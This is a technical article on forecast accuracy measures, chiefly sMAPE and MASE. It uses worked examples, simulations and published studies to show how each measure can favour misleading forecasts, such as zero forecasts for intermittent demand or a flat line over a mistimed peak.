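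Outcomes close to zero also cause trouble. If the outcome is 0.1, a forecast of 0.1 scores 0% and one of 0.3 scores 100%, though the difference may not matter in practice. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) reports that values near zero made sMAPE unstable on both of its datasets, and uses a variant whose divisor cannot fall below about 0.5. With this floor, very small forecasts get some credit when the outcome is zero, but large ones still all score almost the same. A fixed floor also makes the score depend on units, since 0.5 is a much higher floor for sales recorded in thousands than for the same sales recorded in single units.

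### How the level hides the shape

If a series alternates between 5 above and 5 below its level, a flat forecast at that level has an sMAPE of 0.5% when the level is 1,000 and 25.4% when the level is 20. In both cases, the forecast misses the same pattern and has an MAE of 5.

sMAPE does not change if every number is multiplied by a constant, so it makes no difference whether sales are in dollars or cents. But as Castle and colleagues point out, it does change if a constant is added. Temperature is a clear case, because its common scales have different zeros. On days that alternate between 15 and 25 degrees Celsius, a flat forecast of 20 scores 25.4%. The same forecast of the same weather scores 13.3% in Fahrenheit and 1.7% in kelvin.

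This matters little for ranking forecasts within a single series that stays far from zero, because the divisor hardly varies and sMAPE puts the forecasts in nearly the same order as MAE. The level matters much more when an analyst averages over series. Suppose one method predicts every swing in a series around 1,000 and misses every swing in a series around 20, while another does the reverse. Averaged over the two series, the first method scores 12.7% and the second 0.25%. A flat forecast for both scores 12.9%, so getting the shape of the high-level series exactly right improves the average by a quarter of a percentage point.

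Fixed thresholds for a good sMAPE have the same weakness. *Ensemble Forecasting of Power Quality Parameters* (2026) rates an sMAPE below 10% as good, up to 25% as acceptable, and anything higher as poor. On this scale, the flat forecast is good when the series is around 1,000 but poor when it is around 20.

The level can also vary within a series. If a product sells 100 units in its busiest month and 10 in its quietest, a forecast that is 10 too low for the busy month has an error of 10.5% under sMAPE, and one that is 10 too high for the quiet month has an error of 66.7%. A method can therefore improve its sMAPE more by getting the troughs right than the peaks, but a planner deciding how much capacity to build needs accuracy more at the peaks.

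### Naive forecasts on three kinds of series

Castle and colleagues approximated the expected sMAPE of a one-step naive forecast on three kinds of series. The forecasting method is the same for all three, so any differences in sMAPE come from the data. In the table, T is the number of past observations, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the normally distributed quantity, which is either the values, their changes, or their logarithmic growth rates.

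| Series | Approximate expected sMAPE | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent values around a fixed mean | 113 × σ/μ | noise relative to the level |
| Independent changes, starting from zero | 100/T, if μ is much larger than σ | length of the history |
| Independent growth rates | 200 × (g − 1)/(g + 1), where g is the expected growth factor | rate of growth |

For independent values, the average change from one period to the next is 1.13σ and the typical divisor is μ, so the expected score is approximately 1.13σ/μ. If σ is 1, this is 11.3% at a mean of 10 and 1.1% at a mean of 100. The approximation is poor when the mean is close to zero. At a mean of 0.5, the formula gives 226%, which is above the maximum, while the simulated score was 134%.

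A series with independent changes drifts away from its starting point. If it rises by about the same amount every period, the naive forecast always misses by about that amount, but the level in the divisor keeps growing. The expected sMAPE therefore falls from about 5% after 20 periods to 1% after 100, even though the errors are no smaller.

With independent growth rates, the errors grow with the level, so the length of the history has little effect on the score. Steady growth of 5% gives a score of 4.9% however long the series is. The formula fails if growth is erratic, because it ignores the absolute values. For average growth of 2.5% with a standard deviation of 10%, which Castle and colleagues considered representative of the yearly M4 data, the formula gives 3%, while simulation gives 8.3%.

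An average over a mixed collection therefore depends heavily on which series are in it. Suppose a method scores 1% on each of 90 stable series and 100% on each of 10 noisy ones, for an average of 10.9%. Halving the score on every stable series would lower the average by 0.45 points, which is less than the 0.5 points from cutting the score on each noisy series from 100% to 95%. Dividing the average by a benchmark method's average, as the M4 organisers did, does not change how much each series counts.

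Ranking the methods on each series and then averaging the ranks gives every series the same influence. The power-quality study reports average ranks alongside average sMAPE, and *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) uses ranks as its primary comparison. But a tiny improvement can count as much as a large one. Ranks also can't distinguish between positive forecasts in periods where they all get the same score.

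### The forecast that minimises expected sMAPE

Modern Forecasting advised against sMAPE, calling it "a complete mystery" because nobody knew which statistic minimises it. Gneiting had noted that when the weight on an error depends on the forecast, the best forecast has to be worked out case by case. Even so, some properties of the best forecast under sMAPE are easy to derive.

A small increase in the forecast F raises the penalty for outcomes below it and lowers the penalty for outcomes above it. For an outcome A, the penalty changes at a rate proportional to A/(A + F)². The best forecast is therefore a kind of weighted median, with weights that depend on the forecast itself. An outcome close to the forecast has the most weight, and one ten times larger or smaller has about a third as much.

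Suppose next week's sales have a 40% chance of being 1 unit, a 20% chance of being 6 and a 40% chance of being 10. The mean is 5.6 and the median is 6, but the forecast with the lowest expected sMAPE is 10.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 (mean) | 16.2 | 3.68 | 79.7% |
| 6 (median) | 16.4 | 3.60 | 77.1% |
| 10 | 35.6 | 4.40 | 75.5% |

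Moving the forecast from 6 to 10 removes a 50% penalty when sales are 10 and adds one when sales are 6. When sales are 1, the error grows from 5 to 9, but the penalty rises only from 143% to 164% because it is already close to its maximum of 200%. A forecast can therefore improve its sMAPE by ignoring the weeks with very low sales.

For positive outcomes that can take only certain values, the best forecast under sMAPE is always one of those values. Plotted against the logarithm of the forecast, the penalty for each outcome has a sharp low point where the forecast is exactly right and flattens out on either side. Between two neighbouring outcomes, the sum of these curves arches upwards, so its lowest point is at one end. For a fair die, the best forecast is 4 under sMAPE and 2 under MAPE, while the mean is 3.5.

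For a log-normal distribution, the median is the best forecast under sMAPE, as it is under MAE. The logarithm of a log-normal variable is symmetric around the logarithm of the median, and sMAPE gives the same penalty to forecasts that are too high or too low by the same ratio.

This is compatible with the finding that sMAPE favours high forecasts, because that finding concerns noisy forecasts. Castle and colleagues found that the best amount to add to every naive forecast of independent normal noise was roughly σ²/μ. In simulations with σ = 1, it was 0.09 at a mean of 10 and 0.57 at a mean of 2, while for MASE it was close to zero. Raising all the naive forecasts helps because sMAPE penalises the low ones more than the high ones. A flat forecast at the true mean has no such noise, and gains almost nothing from being raised if σ is small relative to μ.

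None of this makes sMAPE favour a forecast that varies from week to week. If every future week is like the one in the example, with possible sales of 1, 6 or 10, the best forecast under sMAPE is a flat line at 10, the highest of the three.

### The dispute over keeping sMAPE

Hyndman recommended on his blog, Hyndsight, using MAPE where it makes sense and MASE otherwise. His history of percentage errors later opened the 2025 Foresight feature on sMAPE.

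Smyl (2025), in *Sparse-Proof sMAPE*, tried to repair the measure instead. The proposed version, msMAPE, is meant to handle both large values and sparse series, provided that no outcome or forecast is negative. In a commentary on msMAPE, *Know Your Errors!*, Kolassa (2025) urged forecasters to use simulation to learn how any error measure behaves in different situations. This is sensible advice for any repair, since fixing one weakness can introduce another, as when a fixed floor makes the score depend on the units of the data.

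The following year, Kolassa went further and argued that forecasters should not use sMAPE at all. One reason is the 200% score for zero outcomes. Another is that if the outcomes are counts, the forecast with the best sMAPE is always a whole number. A third is that if enough of the outcomes are zero, the best forecast is zero, which is typically useless.

Because sMAPE rewards whole-number forecasts, the best-scoring forecast can miss a real seasonal pattern. Suppose sales follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, and average 0.8 units a week in summer and 1.2 in winter. The best forecast under sMAPE is 1 in both seasons, even though average demand is 50% higher in winter. Absolute error has the same effect here, since the median is also 1 in both seasons.

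sMAPE can favour a forecast of zero even when most periods have sales. Suppose a product sells nothing in 45% of weeks, and otherwise sells 2 or 6 units with equal probability. Mean sales are 2.2 and the median is 2. A forecast of 2 has an expected sMAPE of 117.5%, while a forecast of zero has 110% if correctly forecasting zero counts as no error. A manager who chose the forecast with the lower sMAPE would therefore stock nothing. With this pattern of non-zero sales, zero becomes the best forecast under sMAPE once about 43% of weeks have no sales, compared with 50% under absolute error.

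These calculations fit Kolassa's verdict that sMAPE is either unnecessary or dangerous. When sales are 1,000 and the forecast is 1,050, MAPE is 5% and sMAPE is 4.9%, so sMAPE adds little. The two measures differ most when values are near zero, where sMAPE can reward forecasts that nobody should use.

The best argument for keeping sMAPE is that it is bounded, so a single period can't distort its average as much as it can distort a MAPE average. Castle and colleagues simulated naive forecasts for noise with a mean and standard deviation of 1. The average MAPE was 648%, with a standard deviation of 27,743 points, because a few outcomes were extremely close to zero. The average sMAPE was 109%, with a standard deviation of 71 points. But Castle and colleagues also tried another bounded measure, the mean arctangent absolute percentage error, which converts each percentage error into an angle. It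 needed much smaller corrections than sMAPE, though it also gives every positive forecast the same score when the outcome is zero.

sMAPE is also free of units, and its users like having a percentage to report. The demand-prediction study says percentages are easy to communicate to stakeholders, and *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) calls sMAPE easy to interpret. But the latter also says that sMAPE treats positive and negative errors equally, which is wrong for errors of the same size in units. A score of 40% can mean that a forecast was 50% too high or 33% too low, so the percentage is harder to read than it looks. There is some theoretical support for the formula as well: Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen, in *How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*, offer a derivation of the division by the average of forecast and outcome.

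The remaining argument for sMAPE is that researchers can compare a new method's score with decades of published results from past competitions. Hyndman answered that all the forecasts submitted to the M3-competition are available in an R package, so anyone can rescore them with a different measure. Published figures aren't perfectly comparable anyway. For the Theta method, which had the best sMAPE in M3, Castle and colleagues got 16.72% on the yearly series with their own program. An earlier reimplementation got 16.62%, and the original submission scored 16.97%. These gaps come from differences in how people programmed the method, so a small improvement over a published sMAPE may not reflect a better method.

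## Algebra: what MASE rewards and penalises

MASE divides every error in a series by the same number, Q, the average size of the one-period or one-season change in the past data. The forecast doesn't affect Q, so MASE avoids the quirks of sMAPE's divisor. A forecast that is 50 units too high scores the same as one that is 50 units too low, and a month without sales isn't a problem. Problems do arise when most of a series is zeros, or when an analyst compares scores across horizons or averages them over many series.

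### Ranking forecasts of one series

Q is the same for every forecast of a series, so MASE ranks those forecasts exactly as MAE does, and the conditional median is again the best forecast.

Castle and colleagues note that MASE also stays the same if every value is multiplied by a constant or has a constant added to it. For days that alternate between 15 and 25 degrees Celsius, the flat forecast of 20 had very different sMAPEs in Celsius, Fahrenheit and kelvin, but its MASE, with m = 1, is 0.5 in all three.

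MASE also separates the two forecasts for the sledge shop, which sells 40 sledges in each of three winter months and none in the other nine. The forecast of 41 for winter months and 1 for the rest had almost the same sMAPE as a flat 40. With m = 1 and a long history of identical years, Q is 6.7, so the seasonal forecast has a MASE of 0.15 and the flat one 4.5. (With m = 12, Q is zero because every year is the same, so MASE is undefined.) The best flat forecast is zero rather than 40, with a MASE of 1.5, because most months have no sales.

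### When the best forecast is zero

Ivan Svetunkov demonstrated the problem on the blog Modern Forecasting with a simulated intermittent series of 150 periods. The product had a 40% chance of selling in each period, and when it sold, the amount came from a normal distribution with mean 30 and standard deviation 10. Svetunkov used the first 100 periods to make two flat forecasts, their average and zero, and tested both on the last 50.

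| Forecast | MAE | MSE | MASE, approximate | RMSSE, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of past sales | 15.4 | 265 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Zero | 12.4 | 418 | 0.77 | 0.90 |

The MAE and MSE values are Svetunkov's. The other two columns divide by the scales that a long history of this process would give. RMSSE is a version of MASE that uses squared errors.

The zero forecast has the lowest absolute error because about 60% of outcomes are zero, which makes zero the median. It is useless for stocking, since a shop that followed it would have nothing to sell. Svetunkov concluded that analysts should not use measures based on MAE for intermittent demand, and added that MSE might not suit stock control either. A stock manager may need to know how well each method sets safety stock, the extra units kept in case demand is high.

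The trouble comes partly from scoring each period separately. Suppose the shop orders once every ten periods and scores its forecasts of the ten-period total, with expected sales of 120 units. A forecast of zero now misses by 120 on average, while a forecast of 120 misses by about 40. The measure is still absolute error, but the chance of selling nothing in ten periods is below 1%, so the median is no longer zero.

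### The squared version

The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) replaces the absolute values in MASE with squares. Yohou's *RootMeanSquaredScaledError*, a page of software documentation, gives the formula as

```
RMSSE = √( MSE / S )

S = (1/(T − m)) × Σ (y(t) − y(t−m))²,   for t = m+1, …, T
```

S does not depend on the forecast, so RMSSE ranks forecasts over a given test period as MSE does. In Svetunkov's example, forecasting the average of past sales gives a lower RMSSE than a forecast of zero. This was useful for the M5 competition, which used RMSSE on retail sales with many zeros.

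The square root in RMSSE makes the best forecast depend on the horizon, so it is not always the mean. With only one period to forecast, the root cancels the square, and RMSSE is the absolute error divided by a constant. The best forecast is then the median again, which is zero in Svetunkov's example. Over a long horizon, the mix of zeros and sales varies less from one test to the next, so the best forecast is close to the mean. Without the root, the best forecast is the mean at any horizon. The *mean squared scaled error* function in the Python library aeon leaves out the root by default.

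Squaring also makes the scale sensitive to rare jumps. If a series has 99 past changes of 1 unit and one of 50, Q is 1.5 but √S is 5.1, so the series counts for much less in an average of RMSSEs than in an average of MASEs.

Neither version rewards a forecast for matching the shape of the series. The average of past sales is a flat line at about 12 units, while actual sales are nearly always either zero or around 30. The average is a better guide to total demand than a forecast of zero, but it resembles the series no more closely.

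### Why a MASE above 1 can be good

With m = 1, MASE divides the mean absolute error over the whole horizon by the mean absolute error of one-step naive forecasts, so a score of 2 does not mean the naive forecast would have had half the error over the same horizon.

For a random walk, the naive forecast is the best possible, and its expected absolute error h periods ahead is √h times its error one period ahead. Over six periods, the expected MASE with m = 1 is therefore

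```
(√1 + √2 + √3 + √4 + √5 + √6) / 6 = 1.8
```

No method can beat this on average. *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?* (2026) also warns that its own scores tend to exceed 1 even when a model forecasts well.

When m is 12, MASE divides the forecast's average error by the average twelve-month change in the series. In a random walk, twelve-month changes are on average √12, or about 3.5, times as large as one-month changes, so the best forecast can score below 1 over a horizon of 18 months. The table compares these values with the MASE of Cardt, a method that Castle and colleagues developed after the M4 competition and tested on its data.

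| M4 data | m | Periods forecast | Expected MASE of the best forecast for a random walk | MASE of Cardt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 | 6 | 1.81 | 3.09 |
| Quarterly | 4 | 8 | 1.02 | 1.15 |
| Monthly | 12 | 18 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Weekly | 1 | 13 | 2.53 | 2.30 |
| Daily | 1 | 14 | 2.61 | 3.21 |
| Hourly | 24 | 48 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

Cardt's MASE is close to 1 when m is the length of a cycle and between 2 and 3.3 when m is 1. Of the six groups, its daily forecasts rank worst by MASE but best by sMAPE, at 3.0%.

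The naive forecast's MASE is a better benchmark than 1. Castle and colleagues simulated 10,000 series resembling the yearly M4 data and forecast them with several methods, including Smyl's, which had the best results on the yearly, quarterly and monthly data in the M4 competition.

| Years ahead | MASE of Smyl's method | MASE of the naive forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 2.06 | 2.71 |
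| 4 | 3.27 | 4.94 |
| 6 | 4.67 | 7.51 |

Smyl's method scores above 1 at every horizon, yet its error six years ahead is 38% smaller than the naive forecast's.

A MASE below 1 does not guarantee that a forecast beat the naive one over the test period, since that period may be calmer than the past. The shop's seasonal naive forecast had a MASE of 0.83, but the naive forecast scored 0.42. Svetunkov calls MASE uninterpretable, because a value such as 1.3 means nothing in itself, even to a reader who knows that the scale is a one-step naive error on past data. Dividing the MAE of one method by the MAE of another over the same test period is easier to explain, since a ratio of 0.96 means that the first method's errors were 4% smaller on average.

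### How the scale weights each series

Dividing by Q only changes the units of the errors within a series, but it affects how much each series counts in an average over several. If a forecaster reduces the MAE by one unit, the MASE falls by 1 for a product whose past sales changed by one unit a week on average, but by only 0.05 for one whose sales changed by 20.

Dividing errors by the size of past changes makes sense if a calm past means that the future is easy to forecast, but it can badly distort the score when a calm series suddenly moves. Suppose a product's sales have changed by half a unit a week, and a promotion then adds 30 units. A forecast that misses the promotion scores 60 for that week. In an average over 100 series, this miss adds 0.6, which could easily be more than the difference between the best and worst methods on the other 99. If past sales were exactly constant, the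 score would be infinite. Castle and colleagues set it to zero in that case, which treats any forecast of the series as perfect.

A short history makes Q unreliable. With two years of monthly data (m = 12), Q is the average of only 12 differences. In one of the simulated processes in *Foundation or Formula?*, the standard deviation of Q between repetitions was 33% of its mean with this much history, compared with 9% with 200 observations. In another process, it was between 34% and 44% of the mean at every history length. *Foundation or Formula?* therefore treats the levels of MASE in those scenarios as imprecise and bases its conclusions on ratios between methods tested on the same series, where errors in Q largely cancel.

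The choice of m matters most for shape, because it changes how heavily MASE penalises a forecast that misses a seasonal pattern. Suppose a product sells about 80, 100, 120 and 100 units in the four quarters of the year, and each quarter differs by 4 units from the same quarter a year earlier. Q is then about 20 with m = 1 but 4 with m = 4.

| Forecast | Typical error | MASE with m = 1 | MASE with m = 4 |
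|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line at 100 | 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Last year's values repeated | 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The seasonal forecast wins by the same ratio in both columns, but its lead is 0.3 points with m = 1 and 1.5 with m = 4. For a random walk, the same change in m doubles Q and so halves every difference between methods. In a collection that contains both kinds of series, moving from m = 1 to m = 4 therefore gives the seasonal one ten times as much weight relative to the random walk. An analyst who wants the average to reflect seasonal shape should set m to the length of the cycle.

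Researchers use different values of m even for data of the same frequency. M4 used m = 1 for weekly data, while *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) uses m = 4. Published MASEs for weekly series can therefore differ greatly even when the forecasts are identical.

### Growing series with long histories

Castle and colleagues also approximated the expected MASE of one-step naive forecasts, with m = 1, for the three kinds of series they had used to examine sMAPE. In the table, g is the expected growth factor and T is the number of past observations. The simulations used 15 past observations, and the values, changes or growth rates had a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

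| Series | Approximate expected MASE | Simulated MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Independent values around a fixed mean | 1 | 1.14 |
| Independent changes | 1 | 1.05 |
| Independent growth rates | T × (g − 1) / (1 − g^(−T)) | 1.4 |

The first two values are 1 because the next change has the same expected size as the past ones. The simulated scores are a little higher, partly because Q is an estimate. Underestimating Q raises the score by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

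When a series grows by a steady percentage, its changes grow too, so the latest change is larger than the average past change. In period T + 1 the series rises by g^T × (g − 1) times its starting value, while the average past rise is (g^T − 1)/T times the starting value. Dividing the first by the second gives the formula in the table. With growth of 5% per period, the naive forecast has a MASE of 1.6 after 20 periods and 5.0 after 100, while its sMAPE is 4.9% in both cases.

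In an experiment with simulated yearly data, Castle and colleagues forecast six years ahead with the Theta method, first from histories of 28 observations and then from histories of 250, of which the method used only the last 40. The sMAPE rose only from 16.6% to 17.1%, but the MASE rose from 4.0 to 23.3 because Q still included changes from the distant past, when the series were much smaller. When MASE is averaged across series, a growing series with a long history can therefore outweigh several similar series with short histories.

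An analyst could compute Q from recent data only, but must then use the same Q for every method. epftoolbox's *rMAE*, a documentation page for software that forecasts electricity prices, objects to MASE because models trained on different stretches of history would have different scales, and a combination of such models would have no obvious scale. Both problems disappear if the analyst computes Q from one stretch of history for all models, whatever data each was trained on.

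With a rolling origin, the available history grows as the test goes on. In a January 2026 Hyndsight post, *Rolling scaled forecast accuracy*, Hyndman asked whether the scaling factor should be recalculated every time. Some software does this, such as TH Köln's *processing.forecast_scoring.mase_scaling_factors*, which computes a new scale for each target period from all earlier observations.

Recalculating the scale, Q, at each origin can change the ranking of forecasts within a single series. Suppose Q is 2 at the first origin and 4 at the second. Forecaster A misses by 4 and then by 5, while forecaster B misses by 2 and then by 8. A has the lower MAE, at 4.5 against 5. But A's scaled errors are 2 and 1.25, averaging 1.63, and B's are 1 and 2, averaging 1.5. If Q stays fixed at its value from the first origin, MASE ranks the forecasts in the same order as MAE. Recalculating Q makes more sense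 if the values in the series grow so much during the test that the later errors would otherwise dominate.

### Should analysts average ratios or their logarithms?

Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, object to MASE's use of the arithmetic mean across series. Suppose a method halves the naive forecast's error on one series and doubles it on another. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so the method looks 25% worse than the naive forecast. If the method is the benchmark instead, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and the naive forecast looks 25% worse than the method. The geometric mean is √(0.5 × 2) = 1 in both cases.

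Davydenko and Fildes therefore propose the average relative MAE. For each series i, the analyst divides the method's MAE by the benchmark's MAE over the same test periods and at the same horizon, which gives a ratio r(i). The measure is the geometric mean of these ratios, weighted by the number n(i) of forecasts for each series:

```
AvgRelMAE = exp( Σ n(i) × ln r(i) / Σ n(i) )
```

Relative MAE compares the method's and the benchmark's errors over the same test period, so a value below 1 means that the method beat the benchmark in terms of the typical ratio of their errors. The choice of benchmark can't change the ranking of methods. In an example from Svetunkov's blog post, with 111 monthly demographic series from the M3-competition, complex exponential smoothing had a relative MAE of 0.634 against the naive forecast, and an automatically chosen exponential smoothing model had 0.880. When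 Svetunkov made the second method the benchmark, the first scored 0.72, which is 0.634 divided by 0.880.

Davydenko and Fildes tested their measure on 6,882 monthly observations of 412 products from a consumer goods maker. Software forecast each product one month ahead, and the company's experts could then adjust the forecast. Davydenko and Fildes used the measure to assess whether these adjustments helped.

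| Measure | Upward adjustments | Downward adjustments | All adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE, before and after | 38.9% → 61.5% | 70.5% → 45.1% | 47.9% → 56.9% |
| MASE, before and after | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.70 | 0.96 → 0.90 |
| AvgRelMAE of the adjusted forecasts | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

According to MAPE, the experts made the forecasts worse overall. MASE shows an improvement of about 6%, and the average relative MAE shows one of about 10%. These two measures disagree only on upward adjustments, where MASE shows no change and the average relative MAE shows a 4% gain, statistically significant at the 5% level. The test is strong evidence against MAPE but only weak evidence against MASE. It also doesn't show which average is right, because it doesn't include what the errors cost the company.

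Doubling an error adds more units of error than halving it removes, but the case for the geometric mean depends on treating the two changes as equal and opposite. If the naive forecast misses by 10 units on each of two similar products, a method that misses by 5 and 20 raises the total error from 20 to 25. A company that pays for every unit of error is worse off, consistent with the arithmetic mean of 1.25.

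Near-perfect forecasts also have a large effect on a geometric mean. Suppose a method has 50% more error than the benchmark on nine series and 99% less on a tenth. Its geometric mean is 0.91, an apparent 9% improvement, while the arithmetic mean is 1.35. If the method gets one series exactly right, the geometric mean is zero whatever its errors on the others. This can easily happen when a method forecasts zero and a short test period has no sales. Davydenko and Fildes suggest trimming the most extreme 5% at each end, which helps if such cases are rare.

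### MASE and tests of equal accuracy

Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, defends MASE on different grounds. The Diebold-Mariano test is the usual way to check whether the difference between two methods' scores could be due to chance. It takes the difference between the methods' losses in each period, averages these differences, and divides the average by its standard error. If the methods are equally accurate and the losses do not have too many extreme values, the result approximately follows a standard normal distribution.

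Dividing every loss by the same Q scales the average difference and its standard error by the same factor, so the test gives the same result for MASE as for MAE. Measures that divide by a different number in each period can give a different result, since a divisor close to zero can produce a very large loss.

Franses checked this by simulation. The outcome was the sum of two equally important variables and some noise. One model used only the first variable and the other used only the second, so neither was better. Franses made 1,000 one-step forecasts with each model and repeated the experiment 10,000 times. The test results followed the normal distribution for squared, absolute and scaled absolute errors, but were far from normal for MAPE, sMAPE, and errors divided by those of the naive forecast in the same period.

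Franses's result for sMAPE comes from Makridakis's 1993 version, which has no upper limit, and from simulated outcomes centred on zero. The version with separate absolute values can't exceed 200%, so it can't produce the extreme losses that cause the test to fail.

Franses's argument concerns the forecasts of one series, while Davydenko and Fildes object to averaging over many, so both can be right. The test also needs enough forecasts to have the power to detect a difference. *Foundation or Formula?* does not use it on real data because three rolling origins per series are too few.

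### The case for averaging scaled scores

Many recent comparisons avoid the arithmetic mean. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* divides each model's MASE by that of a seasonal naive forecast and takes the geometric mean of the ratios. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, reports how often a model beats others (its win rate) and how much it improves on a reference model (its skill score).

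*Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (Corani, Damato and colleagues, 2026) argues that analysts should return to averaging scaled scores. The paper studies scores for predictive distributions, but one of them, the quantile score, is the same as absolute error when the forecast is a median.

In the main simulation, the data came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One model used the correct standard deviation, while the other used 0.85 and so forecast a 99th percentile that was too low. The quantile score for that percentile penalises an outcome above the forecast 99 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. With only four periods in each test, 96% of the tests contain no outcome above the true 99th percentile, and the lower forecast usually scores slightly better in these but much worse in the rest. Over 100,000 tests, the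 wrong model had the better average rank, 1.09 against 1.91, and its geometric mean score relative to the true model was 0.93. Only the plain average score was better for the true model. The wrong model still had the better average rank with 28 periods per test, but not with 100.

The same thing can happen with point forecasts of intermittent sales. Suppose a product sells 10 units in 20% of weeks and nothing in the others, and each test lasts two weeks. A forecast of zero is perfect in the 64% of tests without a sale, so it beats a forecast of 2, the mean, in most tests. A win rate would therefore favour the zero forecast, even though its expected squared error is 20, compared with 16 for the mean.

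Corani and colleagues then compared two models of intermittent demand, the Poisson and negative binomial distributions, on 30,490 retail series from M5. The Poisson's variance equals its mean, while the negative binomial allows for larger spikes. For the 99.5th percentile, the Poisson had the better average rank at every test length up to the maximum of 28 days, but the negative binomial had the better average scaled score at every length, whether scores were scaled by the naive forecast's MAE, the mean of the series, or the past score of a simple benchmark. The true model for these sales is unknown. Corani and colleagues took the negative binomial to be the right choice because it suits such data according to earlier research, and because average ranks moved towards it as the tests grew longer.

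They recommend checking any conclusion with at least two scales, partly because the naive scale may give too much influence to the most intermittent series. They also expect the different summaries to agree once the tests are long enough. That is true when one model is better on every series, as in their simulation, but need not be for a mixed collection.

Suppose 30% of the series in a collection are seasonal. A flat method has a MASE of 1 on every series. A seasonal method scores 0.5 on the seasonal series but 1.25 on the others, where it fits patterns to noise. The seasonal method's arithmetic mean is 1.03, which is slightly worse than the flat method's, but its geometric mean is 0.95, which is better. On a count of wins, the flat method leads by 70% to 30%. Longer tests would not remove this disagreement, because each method is better on different series. Instead of choosing one method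 for the whole collection, an analyst could use the seasonal method only where the past data show a seasonal pattern.

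## Constructed examples: the right shape at the wrong time against a flat line

A forecaster can predict a real peak but put it in the wrong period. The penalty depends on how early or late the forecast peak is, how wide it is, and the score used. Small invented series make these effects easy to calculate exactly.

### A peak one period late

Suppose a product sells 10, 10, 30, 10, 10 and 10 units over six weeks. A flat forecast of 10 is exactly right in five weeks and misses the peak by 20 units. A second forecast of 10, 10, 10, 30, 10 and 10 has a peak of the right size one week late. It is 20 units too low in week 3 and 20 too high in week 4, so its total absolute error is twice the flat line's, an effect forecasters call the double penalty.

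| Forecast | MAE | MSE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat at 10 | 3.3 | 66.7 | 16.7% |
| Flat at 13.3, the mean of the outcomes | 5.6 | 55.6 | 36.6% |
| Peak of 30, one week late | 6.7 | 133.3 | 33.3% |
| Peak of 25, in the right week | 0.8 | 4.2 | 3.0% |

The late peak also has twice the MASE of the flat line at 10. A peak in week 6 would score the same as one in week 4, because none of these measures accounts for how far the forecast peak is from the real one.

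The flat line at 10 underestimates total sales, predicting 60 units when the shop sold 80. A flat line at 13.3 gets the total right. It still beats the late peak on MAE, and therefore on MASE, but loses to it on sMAPE.

This reversal comes from the five quiet weeks. The raised line is 3.3 units too high in each of them, which counts as a 28.6% error on sMAPE because sales are low. A 20-unit miss counts as 100%, so a miss one-sixth the size adds more than a quarter as much to the total. The five small misses and the remaining miss at the peak add up to 220 points, compared with 200 for the late peak, which is exactly right in four weeks. The flat line scores better than the late peak up to a level of about 12.7 on sMAPE and up to 15 on MASE.

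The late-peak forecast therefore gains from matching the quiet weeks exactly, and not from having its peak close to the real one. If every outcome and forecast were 100 units higher, the raised flat line would beat it on sMAPE too, with 4.8% against 5.6%.

The last row of the table is a control. A peak in the right week beats both flat lines on every measure, even though it is 5 units too low. Any forecast between 10 and 50 for week 3, with 10 in the other weeks, beats the flat line at 10. Forecasting a peak can improve the scores, but only if the peak is in the right week.

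The late peak is also ambiguous evidence of skill. If sales were 10 in the week before the test, a rolling naive forecast would give the same six numbers. A forecaster who predicted the peak before week 1 had useful information about it, so the reader needs to know when each forecast was made.

### How late can a smooth cycle be?

Real peaks are often wider than one period, and a forecast that is slightly late then overlaps with the outcome. The simplest case is a smooth cycle of length P that rises and falls by a units around a mean μ. The forecast has the right size but comes s periods late:

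```
outcome  = μ + a × cos(2πt/P)
forecast = μ + a × cos(2π(t − s)/P)
```

Subtracting one cosine from the other gives another cycle of the same length. The error therefore rises and falls smoothly too, and the height of its swings is

```
2a × sin(πs/P)
```

A flat line at the mean misses the whole cycle, so its error has amplitude a. Both errors have the same wave form, and over complete cycles the one with the smaller amplitude has the lower absolute and squared error. The shifted forecast therefore has the lower error if 2 × sin(πs/P) is less than 1, which means s is less than P/6.

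The limit is one sixth of the cycle, whether the forecast is early or late. That is two months in a yearly cycle and four hours in a daily one. The table gives the errors for a yearly cycle, averaged over the whole year, as multiples of the flat line's error.

| Shift | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 2 months | 1 | 1 |
| 3 months | 1.41 | 2 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 |

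The same threshold appears in meteorology as a correlation. A user guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, ECMWF (2015), compares the climate average, the usual weather for the place and season, with forecasts that vary as much as the real weather. The two have the same root mean squared error (RMSE) when the forecasts' correlation with the outcomes is 50%. A weak signal stretched to full size also has the same RMSE as a flat line at that correlation. Shifting a smooth cycle by one sixth of its length reduces its correlation with the original to exactly 50%.

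Elsewhere, the guide says that a wave forecast scores worse than no wave at all if it is shifted by half a wavelength or more. For a repeating cycle, the threshold is much lower. The flat line scores better once the shift exceeds one sixth of a wavelength, and the wave forecast's error is largest at half a wavelength.

The one-sixth rule assumes that the forecast cycle is the right size. For a yearly cycle, a forecast cycle half as large as the real one beats the flat line when shifted by up to about 2.5 months, while one that is 50% too large beats it only up to about 1.4 months. A forecast cycle twice the right size at best ties with the flat line, when its timing is perfect.

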